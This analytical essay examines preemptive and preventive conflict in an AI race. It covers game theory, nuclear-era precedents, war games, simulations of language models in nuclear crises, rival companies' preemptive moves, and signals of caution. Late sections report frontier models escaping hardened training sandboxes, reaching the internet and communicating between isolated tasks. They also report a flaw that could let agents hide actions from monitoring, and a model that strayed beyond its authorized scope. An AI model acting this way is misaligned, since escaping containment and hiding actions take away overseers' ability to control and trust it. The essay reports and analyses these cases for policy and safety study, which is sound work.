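Fear can prompt a party to attack a rival preemptively, because the rival seems about to strike, or preventively, because the rival may soon be too strong. An attack is hard to undo, whereas a party that has only misread its rival can usually correct the mistake later.

### The reciprocal fear of surprise attack

In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), the economist Thomas Schelling described how preemptive attacks can arise. A householder hears a noise at night, goes downstairs with a gun and meets an armed burglar. Both would be content if the burglar left. But the burglar may think the householder is about to shoot, and the householder may shoot because he suspects the burglar thinks so. Either could then kill the other in self-defense.

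Suppose a government loses nothing if there is peace, 40 units if it strikes first and 100 if it is struck first. It should strike only if it thinks the chance of an attack is above 40%. During a crisis, it thinks there is a 30% chance that its rival has decided to attack, so it should wait.

The government then remembers that its rival is watching it too and may have become frightened enough to strike first. If there is a 20% chance of this even when the rival has not already decided to attack, the total chance of an attack rises from 30% to 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.2 = 44%, and the government should strike. If the rival can follow this reasoning, it has good reason to fear an attack.

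Schelling noted that such a chain, like a spiral of racing among developers, needs something to create the first doubt, such as a false alarm or a small chance that the other side will act irrationally. How far the doubt then spreads depends on how much a state gains by going first. If the government would lose 90 instead of 40 by striking first, it should wait unless it is at least 90% sure of an attack.

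AI could worsen this problem by leaving less time to check an alarm. Rendall and colleagues warn that a race would speed up the automation of warfare, and that a nuclear power that was falling behind might let machines decide when to launch. They cite the Soviet "dead hand" system as a precedent. Several governments have given assurances that they won't allow machines to make this decision, but it isn't clear that every nuclear power would keep to them.

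Preemptive wars have been rare, however. Dan Reiter, in *Exploding the Powder Keg Myth* (1995), found only three between 1816 and 1980: the First World War, China's intervention in Korea in 1950 and Israel's attack on Egypt in 1967. He argues that frightened leaders usually wait because attacking first is politically damaging.

### The preventive motive

In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), James Fearon shows how two states can fight over a coming shift in power even if they agree about all the facts. The state that expects to fall behind may attack because its rival can't credibly promise to restrain itself once it is strong.

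Suppose two equally strong states are dividing something worth 1 a year for ten years. If they fight now, each has an even chance of winning it all, and each loses the equivalent of 0.1 a year by fighting. War is therefore worth 4 to each and an equal split is worth 5, so both should prefer the split.

Now suppose that from the second year one state will be much stronger, and could leave the other with only 0.1 a year. Even if the rising state gives up everything in the first year, the declining state can expect just 1 + 9 × 0.1 = 1.9, so it does better by fighting at once. The rising state would promise an equal split for all ten years, but it would have no reason to keep the promise after the first year.

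A smaller shift need not cause a war. If waiting would leave the declining state with 0.35 a year, a full concession in the first year would bring its total to 4.15, slightly more than it could get by fighting. The preventive motive is strongest when a state expects a large, sudden and lasting change. People who think superintelligence will arrive through an intelligence explosion expect this kind of change. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum therefore say the danger depends on what a state believes, since it has this reason for war only if it thinks AGI will be decisive.

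### What leaders would have to believe

In *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, RAND researchers Burdette and Demelash (2025) develop a framework of variables that shape the risk of preventive war and apply it to AGI. They consider the political effects of rapid progress rather than whether it will happen. After working through three scenarios, they judge the probability of war to be low in absolute terms.

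Jack Levy listed variables of this kind in *Declining Power and the Preventive Motivation for War* (1987), including the size and speed of the expected decline, the chance of a later war, and the prospects of winning now rather than later. The main questions for AI are as follows.

| What leaders would ask | What the answer looks like for AI |
|---|---|
| **How far will power shift?** | Aschenbrenner expects a decisive advantage. Fearon thinks nuclear weapons will limit it. |
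| **How fast will it shift, and will the change last?** | An intelligence explosion could be very fast, but spies might soon steal the advantage. |
| **What would the rival do with its advantage?** | Many officials in Washington and Beijing expect the other country to seek dominance. |
| **Would an attack stop the rival?** | It could destroy data centers, but researchers would still know their methods and might have copies of their models. |
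| **What would an attack cost?** | The United States and China both have nuclear weapons. |

Leaders have to estimate nearly all of this, which is why their beliefs matter so much. Let $b$ be the chance that a rival is sprinting toward dominance, $L$ the loss if it succeeds, $w$ the chance that an attack would stop it, and $K$ the cost of attacking. An attack is the better bet when

$$b > \frac{K}{wL}$$

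If $L$ is 100, $w$ is 50% and $K$ is 20, leaders should attack once they think a sprint is more than 40% likely. The two readers who drew estimates of 22% and 53% from the same new data center would disagree about whether to go to war. If $K$ is 60, however, the threshold rises above 100%, and an attack would not be justified even if leaders were certain of a sprint. Fear of nuclear retaliation can have this effect.

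Mazarr doubts that intelligence about a rival's AI could ever be reliable enough to justify starting a war. Delaney is more confident in intelligence, at least China's. He expects China to track American projects closely and thinks American security is too weak to prevent it, so China's beliefs about American superintelligence should stay fairly close to the truth. Whether that is reassuring or alarming depends on whether superintelligence would be harmless to China.

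Burdette and Demelash also find that states are more likely to attack to preserve a monopoly on AGI than to prevent one. Another version of their paper, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, reports the same result. Although a state without AGI has more to fear, a state that already has it may be better able to attack and to protect itself from the response. If AGI raised $w$ to 90% and cut $K$ to 10, the threshold would fall from 40% to 11%. Leaders of a state with AGI would also have seen what it could do, rather than having to act on a forecast. A paper whose abstract appears in *Riesgos geopolíticos en una carrera hacia la inteligencia artificial general* also addresses what the first state to develop AGI would do when others challenged its dominance.

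The closest precedent is the American nuclear monopoly, which lasted from 1945 to 1949. Some prominent people, including the mathematician John von Neumann, favored a preventive war against the Soviet Union, but President Truman didn't start one. When his Navy secretary, Francis Matthews, suggested in a 1950 speech that the United States might have to begin a war to secure peace, the administration disowned it. The United States had few bombs at first, and the Soviet army could have overrun much of Western Europe in response. An AGI monopolist might not face these limits, so the precedent is only mildly encouraging.

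If belief in powerful AI makes war more likely, warning governments about it may add to that risk. Import AI, a newsletter that discussed the RAND research, asks whether it is better to explain to policymakers how much AI could change or to avoid the subject and hope that the technology brings stability when it arrives. Avoiding the subject would leave governments unprepared for superintelligence. Rendall and colleagues expect many policymakers to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and they think this makes preventive war less likely but may also lead states to underestimate the danger of losing control.

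Rendall and colleagues give further reasons to doubt that states would fight. Cyberattacks might not stop a rival's program. Missiles might, but it is hard to imagine a government risking nuclear war to stop a nuclear-armed rival from doing something that looks harmless. But Rendall and colleagues don't rule out an attack. The United States risked nuclear war in the Cuban missile crisis, and a state might do so again to keep a rival from gaining a decisive advantage, especially if the rival's AI was visibly improving itself.

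War could also begin over Taiwan, which makes a large share of the world's advanced chips and is already a concern for both countries. Rendall and colleagues warn that an AI race could help turn a crisis there into war. This could happen without anyone deciding to bomb a data center, because fear of falling behind in AI would be one more reason not to back down.

### Whether nuclear deterrence would survive

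A preventive war makes sense only if the rival's future advantage is worth fearing. Fearon doubts that AI could make a disarming first strike reliable, and also argues, in the volume by Kreps and colleagues, that AGI could not provide a perfect defense against the missiles that survived. Even a state whose AGI gave it a far larger economy and much stronger conventional forces would therefore still face nuclear retaliation.

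Some arithmetic supports his doubts about a first strike. Suppose a country has 300 warheads and an attacker can destroy each one with 99% reliability. If the attempts are independent, the attacker has only a 5% chance of destroying them all, and on average three will survive. Even with 99.9% reliability, there is a 26% chance that at least one survives. In practice the attempts wouldn't be independent, because one mistaken assumption about how the defender hides its submarines could spoil the whole plan.

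Fearon worries more about small groups using AGI to help make biological, chemical and radiological weapons, and about mass campaigns to undermine societies from within. A preventive war between great powers would do little to stop either.

His argument doesn't cover everything a weaker state might fear. Nuclear weapons can deter an invasion, but a government can hardly threaten to use them every time a stronger rival steals its secrets or wins away its allies. They also can't deter an AI system that has escaped control. The limits of superintelligence are uncertain too. Rendall and colleagues suggest that people who speculate about whether it could disarm a nuclear power may be like gorillas wondering how humans might defeat them. This is a fair warning against overconfidence, but it gives no reason to expect that a first strike would work.

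Leaders might attack even if Fearon is right. Mueller points out in the same volume that fear of a disarming strike could motivate preventive action even if such a strike were technically impossible. Miles Brundage warns that a state might feel an "imperative to strike first" if it thought a rival was about to neutralize its deterrent.

Mueller describes three ways to avert such attacks. A state can protect its AI projects so that attacks seem unlikely to succeed, threaten to retaliate, or offer its rival something that makes peace more attractive. Threats of retaliation deter missile strikes better than cyberattacks, assassinations and sabotage, because a state can't easily punish an attack if it doesn't know who carried it out. A frightened but cautious government would also find these covert attacks the most tempting.

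### Attacks on nuclear programs

States have faced a similar choice over nuclear weapons, which they also expected to shift the balance of power. In *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace* (2010), Matthew Fuhrmann and Sarah Kreps compiled data covering 1941 to 2000 on when states attacked, or seriously considered attacking, the nuclear facilities of countries that did not yet have the bomb. They found that states were most likely to do either when they had already fought the country seeking the bomb, when that country was highly autocratic, and when the two had very different foreign policy interests.

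From an American point of view, China fits all three descriptions. American and Chinese troops fought in Korea, China is an autocracy, and the two governments disagree about much of the world. But China has nuclear weapons, which no target in the dataset had.

In 1963 and 1964, the United States debated whether to use force to keep China from getting the bomb. William Burr and Jeffrey Richelson reconstruct the debate in *Whether to "Strangle the Baby in the Cradle"* (2000). President Kennedy thought a Chinese bomb would be a disaster, and his officials studied air strikes and commando raids from Taiwan. In July 1963 Averell Harriman sounded out Khrushchev in Moscow about action against the Chinese program, but Khrushchev wasn't interested.

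A 1964 State Department study concluded that a few Chinese bombs would not greatly change the balance of power, that China would be unlikely to use them unless attacked, and that China could rebuild whatever the United States destroyed. In September, President Johnson's advisers decided against an unprovoked attack. China tested its first bomb the next month.

American analysts had expected China's first bomb to use plutonium, but it used enriched uranium, so an attack on the plants that worried them most might have missed the source of the bomb. The larger fear, that China would become reckless once it had nuclear weapons, was also mistaken. Less than eight years after the test, President Nixon visited Beijing.

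The Soviet Union considered a similar attack on China in 1969, when the two countries were fighting along their border. A Soviet diplomat asked an American official how the United States would react to a strike on China's nuclear sites. China had a small nuclear arsenal by then, and the Soviet Union did not attack.

In June 1981, Israeli aircraft destroyed Osirak, a French-built reactor near Baghdad. Evidence from Iraq after 2003 suggests that the raid may have strengthened Iraq's pursuit of a bomb, although many people had for years cited it as proof that preventive attacks work. In *Revisiting Osirak* (2011), Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer writes that the reactor was poorly suited to making plutonium for weapons and that Iraq had been drifting toward a bomb without a firm plan. The raid persuaded Saddam Hussein to commit to a secret weapons program based on enriching uranium. According to figures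 that Dan Reiter cites, the number of people in Iraq's nuclear program rose from about 400 to 7,000.

Defenders of the raid can point out that Iraq still had no bomb ten years later, but Iraq had made substantial progress by 1991, when the Gulf War and the inspections that followed ended its program. Nobody can know how quickly Iraq would have moved without the raid. There is much better evidence that the raid made Iraq try harder and hide its work.

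In June 2025 Israel, and then the United States, bombed nuclear sites in Iran. Iran suspended its cooperation with inspectors, who could no longer verify where its highly enriched uranium was.

An attack on an AI company could have similar effects. Before the attack, the company might sell most of its services to ordinary customers and publish some of its research. Afterwards, its government would have good reason to take over the project, give it far more money and move it somewhere hidden. The attack could thus create the secret national sprint that the attacker had feared. It might also cause a shorter delay than in the nuclear case, since a state can buy new chips and copy a model much faster than it can build a reactor.

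### Laboratory games and simulations

There are few historical cases of preemption, and states differ in so many ways that it is hard to tell fear from ambition. Experiments can separate the two, and Dora Simunovic, Nobuhiro Mifune and Toshio Yamagishi designed a game to do so in *Preemptive Strike* (2013). Two players who can't communicate each receive some money and a button. A player who presses the button loses a little money, but the other player loses much more and can no longer press. If neither presses, both keep all their money.

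In this game, the only thing a selfish player gains by attacking is safety from the other player. In a comparison group, only one player had a working attack button, so that player had nothing to fear. Players attacked far more often when both had working buttons. Since the money at stake was the same, fear must explain most of the difference.

The result supports Schelling's reasoning, but the players were strangers who could not talk, inspect each other or retaliate. The same caution applies to a related experiment, the "first-strike game" in Klaus Abbink and Thomas de Haan's *Trust on the Brink of Armageddon* (2014). Governments have more time and far more to lose. They also have advisers, although the experiments on group decisions about foreign policy suggest that advisers may not make them less hawkish.

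Simulations of an AI race are more realistic but less controlled. In the board game Intelligence Rising, usually four teams play governments and technology companies. According to Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025), the game's developers report that companies generally start to race, and stress safety to governments while often giving it a low priority internally. Governments that think they are falling behind sometimes use military force to stop the leader from deploying its most powerful AI. The developers say this concern has grown over time.

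These patterns come from the organizers' observations, so they can't show how often real governments would attack. Players also know that the game will end in a few hours and that nobody will die. But the patterns show that people can choose preventive war without anyone assigning them an aggressive role.

RAND's *Exploring Instability Risks in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry* (2026) introduces Breakwater, a game for studying when rivals in the AI race would resort to cyberattacks or military force to slow each other down, and how players' beliefs about the speed of AI development affect the risks they will take. These are the beliefs that matter most in Burdette and Demelash's analysis. RAND describes its findings so far as initial observations and hypotheses from early plays, so Breakwater can't yet settle whether fear leads to preemption.

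### Language models in nuclear crises

Governments may soon ask AI systems for advice in a crisis, so it also matters how those systems respond to fear. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had three language models (GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash) play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games totaling 329 turns. Each turn, both models assessed the situation and predicted the other's move, then announced an intention and chose an action that did not have to match it. They moved at the same time, so neither could wait to see what the other did.

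The actions ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. To represent accidents, the simulation occasionally replaced a model's choice with a more aggressive one and reported the change only to that model.

At least one side threatened or displayed its nuclear weapons in every game. The table shows how often each model went further.

| Model | Used tactical nuclear weapons | Threatened a strategic nuclear strike | Reached all-out nuclear war |
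|---|---|---|---|
| **Claude Sonnet 4** | 86% of games | 64% | 0% |
| **Gemini 3 Flash** | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| **GPT-5.2** | 64% | 36% | 14% |

GPT-5.2 reached all-out war twice, both times through a simulated accident after it had already chosen a very aggressive action. Gemini deliberately chose all-out war once, by the fourth turn of a scenario about fear of a first strike, the scenario closest to Schelling's problem.

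No model made even a symbolic concession. The most any did was return to its starting position, which accounted for 6.9% of all actions. Threats provoked counter-escalation more often than compliance, as the spiral model predicts. The models also misread each other in familiar ways. Claude took GPT-5.2's restraint for weakening resolve shortly before GPT-5.2 escalated and won. GPT-5.2 thought Claude exceeded its announced intentions because it was bad at judging its own behavior, but Claude did so deliberately.

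Deadlines had the most striking effect. In games without one, GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons 17% of the time and lost every game. With a deadline, it used them in every game and won 75%. A model facing permanent defeat on a certain turn is in much the same position as a state that expects its rival to become unbeatable. The preventive motive may therefore affect AI advisers too, including some that look peaceful in ordinary tests. Payne cautions that the deadlines belonged to particular scenarios, so other features of those scenarios could explain part of the change.

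Part of the aggression may come from the game itself. Each of Payne's games produced a winner, which makes them a poor test of a trust dilemma, where both sides can do well. In *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, League and Dawson (2026) ran a simulation in which two nuclear-armed countries, Red and Blue, faced a crisis over a disputed border. The models set their own goals and described their moves in their own words instead of choosing from a menu. The models carried out some nuclear demonstrations but avoided war.

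League and Dawson then gave Red new tactical nuclear weapons, which tilted the balance in its favor. The models again avoided war, this time without any demonstrations. In a third version, Red had the explicit objective of resolving the dispute on its own terms, and the models used nuclear weapons.

The second version comes fairly close to testing the preventive motive, because Red gained an advantage and Blue did not attack. The third suggests that ambition did more damage than fear, and that the instructions created this ambition. But League and Dawson ran each version only a few times, and they can't tell whether the goals or the freedom to describe moves caused the difference. Others attribute such aggression to training data that contains more writing about coercion than about compromise. If goals are the main cause, a government that tells its AI adviser to win the AI race may get more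 aggressive advice than one that asks how to stay safe.

### Preemption between companies

AI companies do act early because they expect a rival to, as OpenAI did with ChatGPT. Karen Hao and Charlie Warzel reported in The Atlantic in 2023 that OpenAI's leaders had heard that Anthropic was developing a chatbot, and decided to release their own first. OpenAI launched ChatGPT within weeks, in November 2022. Anthropic did have the capability, having trained its first Claude model that summer, but OpenAI had misjudged its intent. Anthropic had chosen not to release the model, partly because it did not want to speed up a race.

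Early release can leave less time for safety work. OpenAI launched GPT-4o on 13 May 2024, a day before Google's annual developer conference. The Washington Post later reported that employees had squeezed the safety tests into one week and that the company had planned the launch party before it knew the results. OpenAI said it had not cut corners but admitted that the launch had been stressful for its staff.

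*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models this kind of haste for AGI. Suppose the first company to deploy gains 10 if all goes well, but there is a 20% chance of a catastrophe in which everyone loses 100. The expected payoff from deploying is 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 100 = −12, while the expected payoff from waiting as a rival deploys is −20. A company that expects its rival to deploy should therefore deploy first, although it expects to end up worse off than if nobody had deployed. The paper calls the conditions that produce this result the "suicide region".

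If the catastrophe causes a loss of 1,000 instead of 100, the company gets −192 by deploying and −200 by waiting. The difference is still 8, because the company would suffer the catastrophe either way. This is the paper's "cancellation effect", in which the size of the catastrophe doesn't affect the decision. A worse catastrophe also enlarges the suicide region, since it makes more deployments harmful without making any less attractive.

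The cancellation is complete only if the rival is certain to deploy. If the rival might hold back, the company in the first example should deploy when it thinks the rival is more than 60% likely to do so. If the catastrophe is a loss of 1,000, that threshold rises to 96%. Fear of catastrophe can therefore still restrain a company that has some trust in its competitor.

Liability can restrain preemption even when rivals don't trust each other. In the first example, a company that expected to pay more than 40 for causing a catastrophe would do better to wait. The paper argues that well-designed liability could deter unsafe deployment even when the risk is existential. The company would probably have to pay in advance, perhaps through insurance or a deposit, because nobody could collect the money afterwards.

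Companies also try to deny one another staff, which can weaken a rival without improving anyone's AI. In 2025 Altman said that Meta had offered OpenAI employees signing bonuses of $100 million. Meta hired several OpenAI researchers, and OpenAI's head of research, Mark Chen, told staff that it felt as if someone had broken into their home. In response, OpenAI reconsidered its pay. Business Insider reported the same year that Google DeepMind was paying some departing staff in Britain not to work for competitors for up to a year.

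Cutting off access is a quick way to preempt a rival. In June 2025 Anthropic sharply reduced the access of Windsurf, a coding company, to its Claude models after reports that OpenAI was about to buy it. Anthropic's Jared Kaplan said that it would be odd to sell Claude to OpenAI and that Anthropic was short of computing power. Anthropic had acted partly to guard against a purchase that fell through the next month. It restored access after a different company bought Windsurf.

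A company can also ask the government to act against its rivals. In March 2025 OpenAI described DeepSeek as state-controlled and urged the US government to consider restricting Chinese models. Domestic rivals also lobby against each other's preferred rules, and each side could reasonably fear the laws the other wants. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, helped fund Leading the Future, a political group that opposes strict state regulation of AI, and in 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to a group that supports more safeguards.

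Preemptive moves by AI companies do less direct harm than a military attack, and ordinary competition explains many of them. Hiring a rival's best researcher, for example, makes sense whether or not a company fears that rival. Early release is the most dangerous move because it leaves less time for testing and gives competitors a reason to rush too. Companies could reassure one another by letting outsiders verify their progress, but *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* finds that verification slows the race during development and adds instability near the end. This is plausibly because a company that can see its rival is about to finish has a strong reason to deploy first.

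## How a cautious developer can show that it is cautious

A developer that could prove its caution would give its rivals less reason to hurry or attack. But a reckless developer will also claim to be cautious, because it gains if its rivals believe it and slow down. A suspicious rival will therefore ignore assurances, so a cautious developer has to do something that a reckless one would lose too much by doing.

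### When a pause is a signal

Suppose a developer can pause training for three months to fix a safety problem. A cautious developer loses only 2 units of value by pausing, because it wanted to spend some of that time on safety anyway. A reckless developer loses 6, because it cares mainly about speed. If rivals accept the pause as proof of caution, they relax, which is worth 4 to either developer. Pausing therefore leaves the cautious developer 2 ahead and the reckless one 2 behind, so only the cautious developer pauses, and its rivals are right to trust it.

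Now suppose trust is worth 8 to the reckless developer, because it could use its rivals' restraint to pull far ahead. It then gains 2 by pausing, so both kinds of developer pause. A rival that thought there was a 40% chance that the developer was reckless before the pause should still think so afterwards.

The pause works as a signal when

$$C_c < V_c \quad \text{and} \quad C_r > V_r$$

where $C$ is the cost of pausing, $V$ is the value of being trusted, and the subscripts stand for cautious and reckless. A longer pause can sometimes restore a failed signal. If costs grow in proportion to length, a pause half as long again costs the cautious developer 3 and the reckless one 9, and only the cautious one will pay. But once the pause is twice as long, the cautious developer has nothing left to gain from it. If trust is worth 12 or more to the reckless developer, no pause of any length will separate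 the two.

This last case should worry anyone who thinks superintelligence would bring decisive power. On that view, a reckless developer could gain enormously if its rivals held back for a few months, so it would accept a very expensive pause of its own to make that happen.

### How large the first step should be

The political scientist Andrew Kydd developed the standard theory of reassurance. His article *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation* (2000) concludes that trustworthy players can reassure each other if they are more willing than untrustworthy ones to take risks for the sake of mutual cooperation.

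In Kydd's model, two players meet twice, and the first meeting usually matters less than the second. Each player knows whether it is a security seeker or an expansionist, but not which the other is. Both types lose the same amount if the other player exploits their cooperation. But an expansionist that cooperates also gives up what it would gain by exploiting the other player, so it has less reason to risk cooperating.

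Yoder and Haynes (2020), in *Signaling Under the Security Dilemma*, turned the model into a laboratory game. In the second round, a security seeker earned \$1 if both players cooperated, 67 cents if it exploited its partner, 33 cents if both defected and nothing if its partner exploited it. For an expansionist, the first two amounts were the other way round. Let $t$ be the chance that a player is a security seeker and $\alpha$ the size of the first-round stakes relative to the second. When $t$ is below one half, these payoffs imply that only security seekers cooperate in the first round if

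$$2t < \alpha < \frac{2t}{1 - 2t}$$

If the stakes are lower than this, expansionists cooperate too, hoping to cheat when more is at stake. If the stakes are higher, even security seekers don't dare to cooperate. When $t$ is one third, the first round can be from two thirds to two times as important as the second.

Kydd infers that security seekers can always find a suitable first step, however little they trust each other. The formula supports this, but the range of suitable steps becomes very narrow when trust is low. If $t$ is 10%, $\alpha$ has to lie between 0.20 and 0.25. Two governments would have to know quite precisely how much they distrusted each other to choose the right step, which is unlikely.

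Yoder and Haynes collected 8,046 observations from 321 people, almost all undergraduates. The signals worked roughly as Kydd expected. Security seekers made fewer than 60% of the cooperative first moves at the lowest stakes and nearly 85% at the highest. Pairs of security seekers were most likely to cooperate in the second round when the first-round stakes were intermediate.

But the players cooperated much less than the model predicts. When each player had a one-in-three chance of being a security seeker, pairs of security seekers ended in conflict 60 to 80% of the time, even with intermediate stakes. Yoder and Haynes had chosen conditions that favored cooperation, so this is a poor result for the theory. They think offensive realists may be wrong about what rational states would do but partly right about how people behave. The result may not apply to governments, because the players were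 students playing for a dollar, and governments can take many small steps instead of one.

The model also gives trust the same value for both kinds of player. That assumption is doubtful for AI if a decisive advantage becomes available only near the end of the race. A reckless developer could then behave well for years and give up little compared with what it would gain by cheating once.

### Gorbachev's concessions

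Kydd applies his theory to Mikhail Gorbachev, who became the Soviet leader in 1985 and had to convince the West that his country no longer wanted to expand. In December 1987 he and President Reagan signed the INF Treaty, which eliminated both countries' ground-launched missiles of intermediate and shorter range. The National Security Archive (2018) notes that Gorbachev made substantial concessions on shorter-range missiles and verification. The Soviet Union destroyed about twice as many missiles as the United States and admitted American inspectors.

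Gorbachev went further on 7 December 1988, when he told the United Nations that the Soviet Union would cut its armed forces by 500,000 troops within two years and withdraw six tank divisions from Eastern Europe by 1991. The excerpts in the Los Angeles Times' *U.N. Address* (1988) show that he promised the troop cuts without waiting for the arms talks in Vienna.

The 500,000 troops were about a tenth of the Soviet armed forces. But Arnold Horelick, a Soviet specialist at RAND and UCLA, thought the six divisions and their 5,000 tanks mattered more, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Political Impact of Soviet Decision Weighed*. A state that planned to invade Western Europe would have wanted those tanks near the border, while a state that wanted only to defend itself could more easily spare them. Withdrawing them was a good signal because it was a much greater sacrifice for an expansionist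 state than for one that wanted only security.

Gorbachev also faced a backlash at home. Many officers had to retire early or move into temporary housing, and the National Security Archive links their frustration to the coup attempt against him in August 1991.

Even so, important people in Washington did not believe Gorbachev. Two weeks before the speech, an American intelligence estimate predicted that the Soviets might describe a reorganization of their forces as a unilateral cut. Savranskaya and Blanton (2008), in *Reagan, Gorbachev and Bush at Governor's Island*, describe testimony that three CIA analysts gave to a Senate committee while Gorbachev was speaking. One dismissed talk of very large cuts as unfounded, then learned later in the session that the Soviets would cut half a million troops. Savranskaya and Blanton think the testimony shows that assumptions about Soviet behavior had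 shaped the CIA's findings more than intelligence had.

Brent Scowcroft, who became President Bush's national security adviser the next month, thought the speech was largely rhetoric and that an early summit would weaken Western resolve. Other officials suspected a scheme to divide the United States from allies such as West Germany, according to the Center for History and New Media's *National Intelligence Council Memorandum, Status of Soviet Unilateral Withdrawals*. They had some reason to be cautious, since Soviet conventional forces in Europe would still be larger than NATO's after the cuts.

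The Heritage Foundation's *Responding to the Gorbachev Announcement* raised the better objection that Moscow might have wanted a rest from competition whatever its long-term aims, because the Soviet economy was failing and its empire was overextended. An expansionist state that can no longer afford its army loses little by shrinking it. The same doubt applies to an AI company that pauses when it is short of computing power or when its newest model doesn't work.

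American intelligence pointed out that the Soviet Union had no formal obligation to complete the withdrawals and could adjust them along the way, but thought Gorbachev had a strong interest in showing that he kept his promises (memorandum published by the Center for History and New Media). Western governments could watch the divisions leave. In 1989 the Soviet Union also let communist governments in Eastern Europe fall without sending in troops, which an expansionist would have been very unlikely to do.

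Reassurance therefore worked, but slowly. The National Security Archive blames the Bush administration's hesitation for the loss of at least a year of arms reductions. ChinaTalk estimates the whole American lead over China in AI at only six to seven months. The Soviet Union would also have needed time to bring its tanks back, which would have given NATO some warning, whereas a developer can restart a training run almost at once.

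### The signals of 2026

AI companies and governments made several gestures of restraint in 2026. Most of them are weak evidence of good intent, because a reckless developer would probably have made them too.

| Signal | What it cost | Who could check it | Would a reckless developer do the same? |
|---|---|---|---|
| **OpenAI's training pauses** | Days or weeks of work on its best models | Staff and evaluators with inside access | Probably, after a serious accident |
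| **Anthropic's pause** | Several weeks of work in its riskier training environments | Staff and evaluators with inside access | Probably, after a serious accident |
| **Shelving GPT-6.1 Astra** | Sales from a planned October release | Anyone can see that it is not on sale, but only insiders know how OpenAI uses it | Perhaps, if it cared more about capability than sales |
| **Anthropic's embedded evaluators** | Privacy, and control over what outsiders publish | The evaluators, and the public through their reports | Less likely, if the evaluators can see failed tests |
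| **OpenAI's pledge to match them** | Little until the evaluators have access | The evaluators, once they have access | Yes |
| **The White House accord** | Little, since it has no legal force | Outside auditors that the companies work with | Yes |
| **The US-China AI dialogue** | Officials' time | Each government | Yes |

In August OpenAI announced that it had paused for two weeks some of its reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results. It also kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August. In September it again paused work on its most capable models, after a research model gained limited access to the internet. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that training resumed on 1 October.

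OpenAI dated the incident that led to the September pause to 20 September, so the pause lasted at most eleven days, or about a twentieth of the American lead over China. OpenAI did not publish its account of the restart until 23 October, so for three weeks a rival that relied on public statements could have believed that the pause was still in force.

Anthropic wrote on 31 August, in *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, that it had halted outside tests of its models' hacking ability and paused its higher-risk reinforcement learning for several weeks. Its other training could continue, so the pause probably delayed its work by less than those several weeks.

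Both companies paused after their own models had caused trouble. A reckless or expansionist company would also have paused if its agents had attacked someone else's computers, because it would want to control its own system and would face lawsuits, regulators and worried customers. The pauses do show that these companies can stop, which a rival might have doubted.

More evidence has emerged since October about how OpenAI used the pause in training. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* describes how the company moved training into offline environments and had its strongest models try to break out of them. The models escaped from hardened virtual machines, found new routes to the internet and communicated between tasks that should have been isolated. OpenAI says it fixed the flaws before resuming training.

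On 22 October METR and Redwood Research reported further weaknesses found in a pilot review earlier in the year. One could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had patched everything that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes. A rival trying to judge whether OpenAI is careful therefore has good evidence that the flaws existed, but has to rely on OpenAI's word that they were fixed.

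Slowing down costs a company more when it is under financial pressure. Connor Martin's *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint* notes that OpenAI and Anthropic were both preparing to go public at valuations above a trillion dollars, and that AI stocks fell after their leaders called for a slowdown. Altman said that safety concerns would delay OpenAI's public offering. Martin thinks the companies see their situation as a prisoner's dilemma in which neither will slow down without some assurance that the other will too.

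A company can make a large sacrifice and still fail to show that it is cautious. If a delay would hurt cautious and reckless companies equally, it helps observers tell them apart only if the reckless company values being trusted less.

According to Reuters, citing a Wall Street Journal report of 28 September, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra after the model did not reliably stay within its authorized scope in internal tests. Shelving the model is a better signal than the pauses if the worry is that OpenAI will sell anything it can, because a company that cared only about sales might have released it with a warning. It is a poor signal to a rival that fears a sprint, because OpenAI could still use the model in its own research.

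### Evaluators, accords and hotlines

Anthropic has the strongest claim to having sent a costly signal. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), it announced on 15 October that it had begun giving a METR team the kind of access its employees have. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that six METR employees received company hardware, office space and tools broadly comparable to those of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams.

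METR can publish its findings without Anthropic's approval. Anthropic can ask it to remove only certain kinds of information, such as customer data, legally privileged material and some details of model architecture. According to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, METR can also tell the public what kind of material it removed and whether it agreed with the removal.

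This arrangement is riskier for a reckless developer than for a cautious one. If a company ignores failed tests, six people who can read its internal documents may find out and publish it. A company that acts on its test results has much less to fear from them. The arrangement also continues after the announcement, so a company would have to keep up any deception for as long as the evaluators stayed.

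Giving independent researchers employee-level access has limits as a way to show caution. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs, quoted in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, argues that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab". The resident examiners at large banks work in bigger teams and have decades of practice. A reckless company might admit a small team because it expected the team to miss things. Anthropic also volunteered for the scheme and chose its evaluators, and an official in Beijing may not trust an American nonprofit to report on an American company.

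Some of Anthropic's evaluators have more freedom than others. METR is so far the only one in the highest of three tiers. The biosecurity group SecureBio, in the lowest tier, does narrower reviews and needs permission to publish them.

OpenAI has promised to match Anthropic's commitment. A reckless company could make the same promise and then delay keeping it, so the access OpenAI grants will be better evidence of caution than the promise. METR and Redwood's pilot review suggests that OpenAI is willing to let outsiders find embarrassing flaws.

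On 29 September Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. They pledged to maintain internal controls and work with outside auditors, but the accord is voluntary and no court can enforce it. Since all six signed, their signatures don't show which of them are careful, though their later actions could. Anthropic mentioned the accord when it announced METR's access, but it had committed to embedded evaluators more than two weeks before signing.

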